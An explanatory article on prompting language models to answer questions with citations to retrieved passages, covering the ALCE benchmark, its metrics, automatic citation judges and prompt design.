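# Prompting language models to cite retrieved passages in long answers

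## The task and why it is done by prompting

In question answering with citations, a system receives a question and has access to a large collection of short texts, called passages. It returns an answer of a few sentences, each with the numbers of one or more passages that support it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes false. Citations make that text easier to check, because a reader can compare each sentence with a short passage instead of researching the subject from scratch.

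Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) define the task formally in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Given a question *q* and a collection of passages *D*, the system returns an answer made of statements *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and each statement *s*ᵢ comes with a list *C*ᵢ of passages from *D*. A statement is in most cases one sentence, which is usually long enough to make a point and short enough to verify. If the answer is a list, each item counts as a statement. They allowed at most three citations per statement because more rarely helped. A sentence like "I'm happy to help" needs no citation, but almost every sentence their models wrote did.

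### One question from start to finish

The question "When did the US break away from England?" has two defensible answers, the declaration of independence in 1776 and the peace treaty of 1783, and a good response gives both.

First, a search program called the retriever ranks the passages in the collection by their likely relevance to the question. For Wikipedia, Gao and colleagues used dense retrievers, which turn the question and each passage into a long list of numbers and rank passages by how close their numbers are to the question's. Dense search was slow and expensive for a much larger web collection, so there they used BM25, an older method that scores the words a passage shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. In both cases they kept the 100 top-ranked passages for each question, but normally gave only the first few to the language model.

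*Generate, Discriminate, Evolve* (2025), a paper on keeping answers faithful to their sources, prints in full five passages for the independence question. Passage 1 is about American troops in Saudi Arabia. Passage 2, from the article "Decolonization of the Americas", gives July 2, 1776 as the date of the declaration and 1783 as the year Britain acknowledged American independence. Passage 3, from "American Revolution", gives the date of the Treaty of Paris, September 3, 1783. Passages 4 and 5 are about decolonization in the twentieth century. Only passages 2 and 3 contain the answer, so the model has to pick them out of the five.

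Next, a small program assembles the prompt, the text that the language model receives. In the 2023 study, the prompt contained an instruction to answer from the search results and cite them, then the numbered passages with their titles, the question, and the word "Answer:". Two worked examples came before these, each with its own question, passages and cited answer, so that the model could pick up the format even where the instruction alone was not enough.

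The model then continues the text. With the five passages above, a well-cited answer would put the number 2 after a sentence about the declaration and the number 3 after a sentence about the treaty. Passage 2 would be a poor citation for the treaty sentence because it mentions 1783 but neither the treaty nor the day. Such errors are easy to make and overlook because the passage is on the right subject and has the right year.

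### What "frozen" means, and why people work this way

A frozen model is one whose weights, the numbers set by training that determine what the model writes, stay fixed. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant Frozen Language Models* (2022) used the word for very large models that worked from retrieved text without being retrained for that job. Freezing rules out fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), reinforcement learning from people's ratings, and any scheme that trains the model and the retriever together. Everything around the model can still change, including the input text, the number of calls, and what other programs do with the output. Those programs may include trained models.

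A model is called "frozen" if the person building the system cannot alter it, even though it has already had plenty of training. ChatGPT, for example, had learned to follow instructions, which prompting depends on, and its developer may even have trained it on cited answers.

Prompting is often the only option. *REPLUG* (2023) describes models such as GPT-3, whose owners let users send in text and get text back but not see or modify the weights. Earlier systems that combined retrieval with a language model had mostly relied on updating the model's weights, so their methods did not carry over.

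Training a model to cite also requires many examples of answers with good citations, and few existed. Gao and colleagues found none in the three datasets they used. For each prompting run, they needed only two worked examples, drawn from a pool of four. The best-known systems trained to cite needed thousands. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and write answers that refer to them. They gathered around 6,000 demonstrations from people using the same text-based browser as the model, plus some 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, to back its claims with word-for-word quotations. They first tried to build training examples from an existing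 question dataset, but got poor models with little variety. So they prompted the model, not yet trained to quote, for tens of thousands of candidate answers, had people rate them, and kept about 5,000 good ones as training examples.

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on questions designed to attract common misconceptions and found that it could quote misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. Prompted systems have the same limit, because a citation can show that a source supports a sentence without showing that the source is right.

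Work on training has continued, but in *A3*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still name the scarcity of high-quality training samples as a significant challenge.

Cost is now a weaker reason to choose prompting over fine-tuning. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant Frozen Language Models* called it prohibitively expensive to fine-tune huge models to handle 100 or more retrieved documents, and noted that the models fine-tuned for this typically had fewer than a billion weights. Cheaper techniques have since spread. *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve* used one on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card that trains a small set of added weights and stores the original ones in compressed form. Prompting also has running costs, because every call has to process the instruction, the worked examples and the passages again. For someone who has the weights, a good training set and a steady stream of similar questions,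 training may well be cheaper.

Prompting makes it easy to change models, because a prompt can quickly be reused with another model, while fine-tuned weights are specific to one. In the code repository for *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, the model's name is a single command-line setting. Some of the smaller models in the study needed a shortened instruction, but switching models requires no new data or training.

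Most research in this area uses prompting. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber) surveys 134 papers on generating text with supporting evidence, collected in February 2025. Of these, 78% use prompting and 45% use training, with some using both.

### The 2023 benchmark

Before 2023 it was hard to tell which way of prompting worked better, because nobody outside could repeat the published experiments. The systems depended on commercial search engines and paid human raters, and some of the models were closed. Gao and colleagues therefore built ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), a benchmark with fixed questions and document collections that scores answers automatically. It also supplies 100 retrieved passages for each question, so two methods can start from the same evidence.

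Gao and colleagues took the questions from three existing datasets. They chose these datasets because the questions are factual, need answers with several parts, and require a system to combine sources.

| Dataset | Kind of question | Example | Reference answer | Collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Ambiguous, factual | When did the US break away from England? | 65 words on average | Wikipedia, 21 million passages |
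| QAMPARI | Factual, with a list as answer | Which films have Gong Li as a member of their cast? | 13 items on average | Wikipedia, 21 million passages |
| ELI5 | How, why and what | How do student loans affect getting a mortgage? | 131 words on average | Sphere, 899 million web passages |

ASQA questions look simple but have more than one correct answer. In *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) give the example "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" France had two rulers that year because a revolution replaced one with the other. A list of two names would puzzle most readers, so the people who wrote the reference answers had to cover each reading and explain why the question was ambiguous.

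QAMPARI asks for lists whose items usually sit in different passages. The lists average 13 items, but *QAMPARI* (2022) reports a median of 7 for its test questions, so a minority of very long lists pulls the average up. ELI5 takes its questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations. Stelmakh and colleagues point out that such questions can have a great many acceptable answers, which makes it hard to define what a correct one must contain.

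Gao and colleagues say they sampled 1,000 questions from the development set of each dataset. That figure must be rounded for ASQA, whose development set contains only 948. The Wikipedia text dates from December 20, 2018. Sphere is a filtered portion of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the researchers removed pages from Reddit, where the ELI5 reference answers were written. They acknowledge that the three datasets leave out some harder tasks, such as mathematical reasoning and questions that take several steps to answer.

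They cut both collections into 100-word passages. Commercial systems of the time, such as Bing Chat, often cited whole web pages, so a reader might have to search a long article for the one relevant line. Short passages are quicker to check, and more of them fit into a prompt. However, cutting at every hundredth word can split sentences. The passage that mentions the Treaty of Paris begins partway through a sentence about Yorktown and ends partway through one about the Constitution.

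The benchmark has stayed in use longer than the models it first tested. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (August 2026) uses ALCE's retrieved passages for all three datasets.

### The limit that shaped the methods

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Menick and colleagues report that text is about a quarter as long in their model's tokens as in bytes, or roughly four characters of English per token. At that rate, a 100-word passage is about 150 tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in and write in one call, so the prompt and the answer must share it.

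The models in the 2023 study had windows of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. In practice, about three passages per question fitted into a window of 2,000 tokens and five into one of 4,000, the window size of the standard version of ChatGPT. So few fitted because the prompt also included two worked examples, each with its own passages. A prompt with five passages for the actual question therefore contained fifteen in all, or about 2,250 tokens by the estimate above. The window also had to hold the titles, the instruction, the example answers and the new answer. In the smaller window, going from three passages per question to four would raise the passages alone from about 1,350 tokens to 1,800, leaving about 250 for everything else.

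The retriever had found 100 passages, so a system that could show the model only five had to ignore the other 95 or find a way around the context window's limit. For a question like the one about Gong Li's films, five passages could easily be too few. By 2026 the limit was less restrictive, and the experiments in *The Laws of Context Allocation* draw on the top 30 passages for each question.

The simplest method, full-passage prompting, stays within the limit by putting the full text of only the top few passages in the prompt. Gao and colleagues called it VANILLA. Other methods replace each passage with a summary or a snippet so that more sources fit. Interactive checking (INTERACT in the 2023 study) starts with the short versions and gives the model the full text of the passages it selects. A model can also run its own searches while it writes, seeing one result at a time. Some systems choose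 the evidence before writing starts, while post-hoc citation looks for supporting passages after the answer is finished. After any of these methods, a system can also generate several drafts and keep the best-supported one, or correct citations that don't support their claims. Retrieving before writing is the most common order. Of the 126 approaches Schreieder and colleagues counted that rely on external evidence, 58% retrieve it before writing, 18% after writing and 4% during writing. In most of the rest, the user supplies the sources and no retrieval takes place.

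## How answers and citations are scored

ALCE scores an answer's correctness and its citations separately, because either can be good when the other is bad. Correctness measures how much of the reference answer the response contains. Citation quality measures how well the cited passages support the response. Gao and colleagues also computed MAUVE, which compares machine-written text with human text as a rough measure of fluency. They used it mainly as a sanity check, because most models wrote fluently and MAUVE is sensitive to length and style.

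### Correctness

The three datasets need different correctness scores because their reference answers take different forms. For ASQA, the score is exact-match recall, the share of the dataset's short answers that appear word for word in the response. If the short answers to the independence question are the dates in 1776 and 1783, a response that gives only the 1776 date scores 50%. The dataset lists alternative forms of each answer, and any of them counts. The score is quick to compute and repeatable, but string matching does not check whether the sentence around a date is true. A response that swapped the dates of the declaration and the treaty would score 100%. The score also does not fall when a response adds false statements to the right ones.

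For QAMPARI, precision is the share of items in the response that are on the reference list. Recall is normally the share of the reference list that the response contains. Gao and colleagues instead used recall-5, which gives full marks for any five correct items, because people who ask such questions often want only a few examples. A response with five correct Gong Li films scores 100% on recall-5 even if the reference list has 13.

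ELI5 has no short answers to look for, and earlier work scored it with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a response shares with the reference answer. That score is easy to game, since returning the top retrieved passage got 19.1, close to ChatGPT's 20.6. Gao and colleagues had InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, turn each reference answer into three short claims. An entailment model then checked whether the response established each claim. Claim recall is the share of claims established. On this measure, the copied passage scored 3.0 and ChatGPT 12.0. When ChatGPT received passages selected for containing the reference claims, its claim recall rose to 21.3, while its ROUGE-L score barely changed.

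Both steps in claim recall introduce errors. In a manual check of 120 claims, 112 were relevant and true to the reference answer, and the entailment model's labels matched the human labels 80% of the time. Three claims also cannot cover every good answer to an open question. ChatGPT's score of 12.0 therefore does not mean that 88% of what it wrote was wrong.

### Citation recall and precision

The citation scores use the same entailment model, TRUE, which has 11 billion weights. It takes two texts and returns φ(*p*, *s*) = 1 if text *p* establishes statement *s*, and 0 if not. For a statement *s*ᵢ with the set of citations *C*ᵢ:

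recall(*s*ᵢ) = 1 if *C*ᵢ is not empty and φ(all passages in *C*ᵢ joined together, *s*ᵢ) = 1; otherwise 0.

The citation recall of a response is the average of its statements' recall scores. If the language model was given summaries instead of the passages, the score also depends on whether the entailment model receives the summaries or the passages.

Joining the passages matters because some statements need more than one passage to support them. In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) give the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on March 28, 2004, so both are needed to support the answer.

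Precision applies to single citations. A citation *c* of statement *s*ᵢ is "irrelevant" if both of these hold:

(a) φ(*c*, *s*ᵢ) = 0, so the passage does not support the statement alone; and

(b) φ(*C*ᵢ without *c*, *s*ᵢ) = 1, so the other passages support the statement without it.

A citation gets a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The recall condition is necessary because of part (b). If the full set of passages fails to support a statement, a smaller set will normally fail too, so no citation would count as irrelevant. Under part (a), if two passages each fully support the statement, neither is irrelevant. Gao and colleagues wanted this because human writers often cite more than one source for an important claim, such as medical advice.

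Take a response with three statements and six citations:

| Statement | Cited passages | What supports it | Recall | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1 and 2, only jointly | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 2 | 3 | Nothing | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 5 | 4 and 5, only jointly | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Whole response | | | 2/3 | 4/6 |

In statement 3, the citation of passage 2 is irrelevant because passage 2 does not support the statement alone, and passages 4 and 5 support it without passage 2. Passage 2 is still a good citation for statement 1. Passage 4 does not support statement 3 alone either, but its citation counts because passages 2 and 5 are not enough without it. The citation of passage 5 also counts. A fourth statement without any citation would lower recall to 2/4 and leave precision at 4/6.

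### Why one score is not enough

Gao and colleagues tried two ways of cheating on ASQA. Both take the top retrieved passage, return all or part of it as the answer, and cite it.

| Response | MAUVE | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with five full passages | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| Whole top passage | 20.8 | 35.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| First two sentences of top passage | 67.2 | 18.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

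A copied passage supports itself, so a ranking by citation scores alone would put a program that copies passages far ahead of ChatGPT. The correctness score makes the problem clear when the program copies only two sentences, but much less clear when it copies the whole passage, which scores only about five points below ChatGPT's answers. In that case the low MAUVE score is a better warning, because the response is much longer than a human answer. Conversely, a response written from memory can have perfect correctness and no citations.

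### How well the scores matched human judgment

Gao and colleagues paid people to judge a sample of responses to ASQA and ELI5 questions from three systems. The systems were ChatGPT with full passages, the same system with the best-cited of four drafts selected automatically, and Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. The automatic and human judgments matched 85.1% of the time for citation recall and 77.6% for precision. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and is 1 when two sets of judgments always match, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision.

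Human and automatic scores agreed more closely on average than on individual judgments. For ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B with no selection of drafts, the averages differed by little more than two points. With selection, recall on ASQA was 83.9 by the automatic measure and 79.3 by the human one. The program had selected drafts by their automatic recall, so it had also selected some that the entailment model had mistakenly scored too high. If a judge is used to select or correct answers, a different judge is needed to measure the improvement.

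The human raters also scored how helpful each response was, but these scores were evidently a poor guide to the quality of its citations. All three systems averaged between 3.7 and 3.9 out of 5 on ASQA, although the raters found only about half of Vicuna-13B's statements fully supported, compared with three quarters of ChatGPT's.

The test for irrelevant citations is the weakest part of the scoring. Human judges agreed with only 66.1% of its flags. The main cause of disagreement is partial support, which the entailment model cannot register because it outputs only yes or no. For example, a statement might contain two facts, A and B, where passages 1 and 2 each establish A and passage 3 establishes B. Passage 1 counts as irrelevant because it does not support the whole statement alone, and passages 2 and 3 support it without passage 1. Passage 2 counts as irrelevant for the same reason. Precision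 is therefore 1/3, although every citation supports part of the statement. The human judges could answer "partially supports", and such citations counted as precise if the full set supported the statement. Gao and colleagues tried prompting ChatGPT to make the same distinction, with poor results.

### Later changes to the metrics

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, redefined relevance to avoid this penalty. A citation is relevant if it supports the statement alone, or if it completes some set of the other citations that was insufficient without it. Passages 1 and 2 now both count because each completes passage 3. A passage that adds nothing is still irrelevant, so the precision of the three-statement response above remains 4/6. Their printed formula omits the condition that the set was insufficient without the citation. A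 program that followed the formula literally would count any citation as relevant whenever the others already supported the statement, and its scores would be too high.

The change can reorder models. Qian and colleagues prompted seven models with passages selected to contain the answers. On ASQA, the precision of GPT-3.5-turbo, a later version of the model behind ChatGPT, rose from 51.87 to 67.57, which moved it from fifth place to a narrow first. On ELI5, its precision rose from 24.87 to 47.24, which moved it from last place to third. Whether extra citations are a fault depends on the reader, who may want one quick check or all the evidence, so Qian and colleagues report both versions.

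They also changed recall, because a sentence that only announces what comes next needs no citation. They leave a statement out of the average if it has no citation and all the retrieved passages together do not support it. But this also excludes invented facts with no citation, so adding one does not lower a model's recall. The change had a small effect in their tests with prompted models, raising recall on ASQA and ELI5 by at most about three points.

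*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes how judges scored citations at TREC, a yearly evaluation campaign run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They gave 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. If a response has one fully supported statement, one partly supported statement and one uncited statement, and each citing statement cites one passage, precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5. To save money, the judges looked only at the first passage each statement cited, so a statement that needs two passages, like the one about the coup in Kinshasa, could get no more than 0.5.

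*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) moved further from entailment. It asked people to rate each statement's citations from 1 to 5 after reading all the retrieved passages, including those the response did not cite. A science-fiction script may support a statement about inertia, but it is a poor citation if a physics book was also retrieved. Raters first decided where each statement came from, and they rated only statements from the retrieved passages. About 13% of statements were not rated, mostly because they followed from earlier parts of the response.

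Buchmann and Gurevych addressed a different problem. If the answer to the coup question is "1960", no choice of documents can support it, and a low recall score blames the citations for a wrong answer. They call this response failure. In citation failure, the answer is right but the citations do not give the complete evidence. Their measure, filtered recall, leaves out response failures:

1. Keep only the questions that the model answered correctly. For short phrases, this means a word-overlap score above 0.7 with the reference answer. For yes/no and multiple-choice questions, the answer must match exactly.
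2. For each remaining question, take the model's first *k* citations, where *k* is one more than the number of documents that make up the known evidence. This removes the incentive to cite everything.
3. Compute the share of the known evidence that these citations include.

Filtered scores were up to about 14 points higher than unfiltered ones. The measure requires short answers that a program can check and a record of the right documents. ALCE's datasets do not have such a record for 100-word passages. The measure also scores each model on a different set of questions. The smallest model in the study answered only 1.1% of the questions in one multi-step dataset correctly, so its filtered score there is based on fewer than 30 questions.

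Scoring citations against known evidence avoids relying on a model to judge whether they support the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych cite work from 2025 in which the accuracy of such judges fell to about 50% in complex cases.

### How far to trust the judges

Gao and colleagues found agreement between human judges and the entailment model in 2023 partly because both answered nearly the same question, whether the given passages support a given statement. Xu and colleagues compared entailment scores of the ALCE kind with broader human ratings and found a much weaker link. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, was 0.409 for the recall of single statements and 0.223 for whole responses. For precision it was 0.170. Their own measure, which uses GPT-4o and follows the same principles as the human ratings, reached 0.731 for statements and 0.668 for responses. The human ratings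 also covered redundancy and the credibility of the source, so these figures do not show that the entailment model was usually wrong about support. It does make some errors, however, because ALCE checks each statement in isolation. For example, the model cannot determine what "it" refers to in "It establishes the concept of inertia".

Judges also differ in strictness. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), Goo, Kim and colleagues tested five automatic judges on 208 human-labeled scientific claims.

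| Judge | Good citations accepted | Bad citations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations | 90% | 54% |
| The judge from OpenScholar, a system for answering scientific questions | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 25% | 97% |

The share of citations scored as unsupported in one set of answers ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the judge. Much of the difference came from strict judges that rejected good citations. The three judges that give graded scores separated good citations from bad about equally well and differed mainly in their cutoffs for accepting a citation. On 300 cited sentences, these three largely agreed about which citations were good but disagreed about which were bad. Of the citations that one judge flagged as bad, another accepted 60% to 80%.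 Citation scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same judge in the same way.

Newer and more expensive models still misjudge citations. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini, on a long report covering 25 subjects in which they had altered about 60% of the claims. One altered claim called the Taylor series a finite sum, while the cited textbook calls it infinite. The judges caught at least about 86% of each kind of alteration, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the good citations. Their agreement (kappa) with the final, human-reviewed labels ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. The differences between judges on factual support were within the margin of error, although the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest. These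 results come from one document with planted errors, in which only 18.4% of the citations supported their claims. Models' own citation mistakes may be harder to spot.

At TREC, GPT-4o was a more lenient judge than people were. It found no support in 18% of 6,742 cases, while the human judges found none in 35%. The difference from the other studies may be partly due to the scale, because a yes-or-no judge has to reject a partly supported statement that GPT-4o could label as partial. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o and the human judge chose the same label, out of three, in 56% of cases, and in 72% when the human could see GPT-4o's label first. People also disagreed with each other. When another person reassessed 537 pairs in a study of the disagreements, that person's agreement (kappa) was 0.27 with GPT-4o and only 0.07 with the original human judge. The 45 competing systems still ranked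 similarly under human and automatic scoring, with a rank correlation above 0.79.

How well models' judgments of citations match people's also depends on the subject. In *MedCite* (2025), a study of citations in medical answers, entailment models specialized in medicine agreed poorly with doctors. The general-purpose open models Llama-3.1 and Mistral agreed with doctors best, ahead of GPT-4o.

Automatic scores are much more reliable for comparing systems than for judging a single citation. A ten-point difference between two prompting methods scored by the same judge is probably real. But a statement that 18% of a system's citations are unsupported means little without the judge's name and error rates.

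### Support and reliance

A cited passage can support a statement even if the model didn't use the passage to write it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if the document was also among those the model retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. Other researchers, including Goo and colleagues, use "faithful" to mean only that the document supports the statement, so "support" and "reliance" are clearer names for the two properties.

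A model might answer that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cite a document that says so. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have generated the answer from its training and then found a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The answer and citation are the same in both cases, so recall and precision are the same too.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show how loose the connection between an answer and its citation can be. Their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. They then copied four words of that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt. To measure how often this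 happens, they also count how many citations go to the same passage when the words have not been added.

A supporting citation is enough for a reader who only wants to check a claim, but someone who wants to know where an answer came from, or whether it would change if the source did, needs to know whether the model relied on the cited document. Wallat and colleagues define two tests for reliance. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or draw on something else. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

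## Giving the model full passages: the prompt and its source labels

Full-passage prompting takes a single call, in which the model writes the answer together with its citations.

### The parts of the prompt

In Gao and colleagues' prompt, a passage's number marks only its position. The same passage can therefore have a different number for the next question, so the program has to record which passage had which number.

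The title restores some of the context that a 100-word passage loses. One passage for a question about raw cookie dough begins mid-sentence, with "is usually pasteurized", but its title is "How Dangerous Is It to Eat Raw Cookie Dough?" The entailment model that scored the citations also received the titles, so a title could help a passage support a statement.

For most systems, the researchers ran the experiment three times with different random draws of the two demonstrations (worked examples) and averaged the scores. Some models kept writing after the answer, so the researchers discarded everything after the line break.

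The prompt instructs the model to write an accurate, engaging and concise answer and lists several rules. Gao and colleagues do not explain each rule, but the error each one is meant to prevent is fairly clear.

| Rule in the 2023 instruction | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Use only the search results | Facts from the model's training that no passage supports |
| Expect some results to be irrelevant | Using a passage just because it is in the prompt |
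| Write in an unbiased, journalistic tone | Opinions and chatty remarks that no source can support |
| Cite for every factual claim | Claims that a reader cannot check |
| Put each number in its own brackets | Ranges and lists of numbers that a simple program may misread |
| Cite one to three documents in each sentence | Sentences with no citation, or with most of the passages attached |
| If several documents support a sentence, cite the smallest set that is enough | Redundant citations that cost the reader time |

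Models do not always follow these rules. Gao and colleagues print an answer to an ELI5 question about why raw cookie dough carries a risk of salmonella when products like Cookie Dough Bites are safe. The last sentence of the answer says that Cookie Dough Bites are safe because they contain pasteurized egg products and heat-treated flour, and it cites passages 2 and 3. Passage 2 reports a government warning about raw flour, and passage 3 describes making dough at home with pasteurized eggs. None of the five passages mentions Cookie Dough Bites or heat-treated flour, and passage 5 mentions an E. coli outbreak from prepackaged cookie dough. The sentence has the right number of citations in the right format, but it breaks the rule about using only the search results.

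The instruction may have made this error more likely because it requires a citation in every sentence and has no rule for questions that the passages don't answer. It also requires citations in sentences that don't need them. Xu and colleagues list several kinds, such as sentences that repeat the question, calculate a number from earlier sentences, or tell the user that the documents contain no answer.

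*VeriCite* (2025) describes a method that checks and refines an initial answer in further steps. Its first prompt keeps the requirement to cite a source for every factual claim and at least one in each sentence. It drops the upper limit on citations and the rule to cite only the smallest sufficient set, and includes an instruction to keep all relevant details.

The prompt in *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) has four short rules and no demonstrations. If the document is irrelevant, the model should answer from its own knowledge and leave out the citation. This suits a user who wants an answer even when the sources don't contain one, and who will treat an uncited sentence with more caution. The 2023 rule is better for someone who wants answers only from the sources, such as a lawyer working from case files.

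### How well it worked in 2023

ChatGPT with five passages was the main baseline in the 2023 study. The table also gives scores for GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, with five passages.

| Dataset | Model | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | ChatGPT | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| ASQA | GPT-4 | 41.3 | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| ELI5 | ChatGPT | 12.0 | 51.1 | 50.0 |
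| ELI5 | GPT-4 | 14.2 | 44.0 | 50.1 |
| QAMPARI | ChatGPT | 20.8 | 20.5 | 20.9 |
| QAMPARI | GPT-4 | 22.2 | 25.9 | 27.0 |

Correctness here means exact-match recall for ASQA, claim recall for ELI5 and recall-5 for QAMPARI. By the automatic measure, ChatGPT's citations did not support about a quarter of the sentences on ASQA, half of the sentences on ELI5, and four-fifths of the list items on QAMPARI.

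Poor retrieval explains only part of this. When Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT five passages selected for containing the reference answers, it found more of the answers on QAMPARI (recall-5 rose from 20.8 to 37.0), but its citation recall rose only from 20.5 to 24.1. On ASQA, citation recall rose by less than a point.

GPT-4 scored slightly higher than ChatGPT on correctness on all three datasets, but its citation recall was lower on ASQA and ELI5. The researchers ran GPT-4 only once because of the cost, and ChatGPT's recall on ELI5 varied by about four points between runs. The seven-point gap on ELI5 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 cites worse, though it clearly did not cite better on every dataset.

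Later researchers still use this method as a baseline. *C²-Cite* (2026) reports a citation recall of 55.9 on ASQA, 35.5 on ELI5 and 16.9 on QAMPARI. These scores are lower than ChatGPT's in 2023, but the three datasets rank in the same order of difficulty.

### What the instruction and the demonstrations contributed

Gao and colleagues also varied the prompt on ASQA, using ChatGPT and five passages. In their short instruction, a single sentence, they asked for a high-quality answer from the search results with proper citations.

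| Instruction | Demonstrations | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 39.5 | 69.6 | 73.2 |
| Full | 2 | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| Full | 1 | 39.8 | 74.6 | 73.2 |
| Full | 0 | 41.9 | 69.3 | 73.4 |

The full instruction raised citation recall by four points. The first demonstration raised it by about five, and the second made no clear difference. Recall with the standard prompt varied by only about one point between runs, so both gains are probably real. Neither change had a clear effect on precision, although the full instruction includes a rule against redundant citations.

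The two gains required very different numbers of tokens. The full instruction takes fewer than 200, while a demonstration with five passages takes at least 750, which was a large part of a 4,000-token window. A builder using ChatGPT who was short of space could have dropped the second demonstration with no loss, and the first with a loss of a few points of recall. Meta's original LLaMA models, however, did benefit from more demonstrations.

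The choice of model mattered far more than the wording of the prompt. LLaMA-13B is a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Vicuna-13B is the same model after instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good responses. With three passages and the short instruction, LLaMA-13B had a citation recall of 10.6 on ASQA and Vicuna-13B had 51.1. Their correctness scores were much closer, at 26.9 and 31.9.

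Gao and colleagues observed that the base models could copy facts from the passages but often cited the wrong passage or none. With passages selected for containing the answers, LLaMA-13B's correctness rose to 34.3, but its citation recall stayed at 10.8.

A larger base model didn't make up for the lack of instruction tuning either. LLaMA-33B scored only 19.5, while the much smaller Vicuna-7B scored 40.3. Instruction tuning didn't guarantee a high score, though, since Alpaca-7B, also tuned from LLaMA, scored 12.3. People who can't change a model's weights can usually still choose which version to use, and one trained to follow instructions is the better choice for this task.

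### How much text one citation should cover

The 2023 benchmark set the citable unit, the piece of text with its own label, at 100 words. Other systems can use a different unit, and OpenAI compares three options in its current guide to formatting citations. Citing a whole document identifies the source but leaves the reader to find the relevant part. Citing a range of lines identifies the exact text but is harder for the model. Citing a block, such as one paragraph of a contract or one retrieved passage, is a compromise between the two, and OpenAI recommends it for most systems.

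A single sentence is quick to read, but it often isn't the ideal unit to cite. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) show why in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using a question about when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The sentence with the answer begins "Designated a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 1981" and goes on to list threats to "the reef". More than half of it is irrelevant, and it doesn't name the reef, so a reader has to go back two sentences to find out which reef this is.

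Chen and colleagues would cite only the opening words of that sentence and the earlier clause that names the reef. They fine-tuned models to do this, so their method can't be used with a frozen model. A longer block is the simplest way around the problem with single sentences.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, measured the effect of the unit's size. They gave whole documents to four open models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, with between 8 and 120 billion weights. They changed only the labels in the prompt, so that each covered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. Another model judged the answers to 585 questions. The main score was citation F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high.

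Wang and colleagues compared statements that cited similar total amounts of text. Blocks of four to eight sentences scored best in 12 of 16 comparisons, and longer blocks scored best in the other four. The correctness of the answers hardly changed. At each model's best block size, it was between 2.3% lower and 4.4% higher than with single sentences.

The best size depended on where the evidence was. For Llama-70B, the best size was four sentences for questions that combine separate facts from several Wikipedia articles, and sixteen for summaries of government reports, where the evidence runs over long stretches of text. The comparison supports the 2023 benchmark's choice of a 100-word unit, which is about five sentences of ordinary prose.

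The benefit of longer blocks is harder to measure, because a cited block counted as relevant if any part of it supported the statement. Longer blocks therefore tend to get higher precision even if the model has not located the evidence any better. In one comparison, the precision of GPT-OSS-120B rose from 0.31 with two-sentence blocks to 0.85 with sixteen-sentence blocks. Wang and colleagues reply that recall, which does not have this bias, usually fell when the blocks became very long. This is good evidence against very long blocks, but it does not show how much of the gain from one sentence to four comes from better citation rather than the scoring rule.

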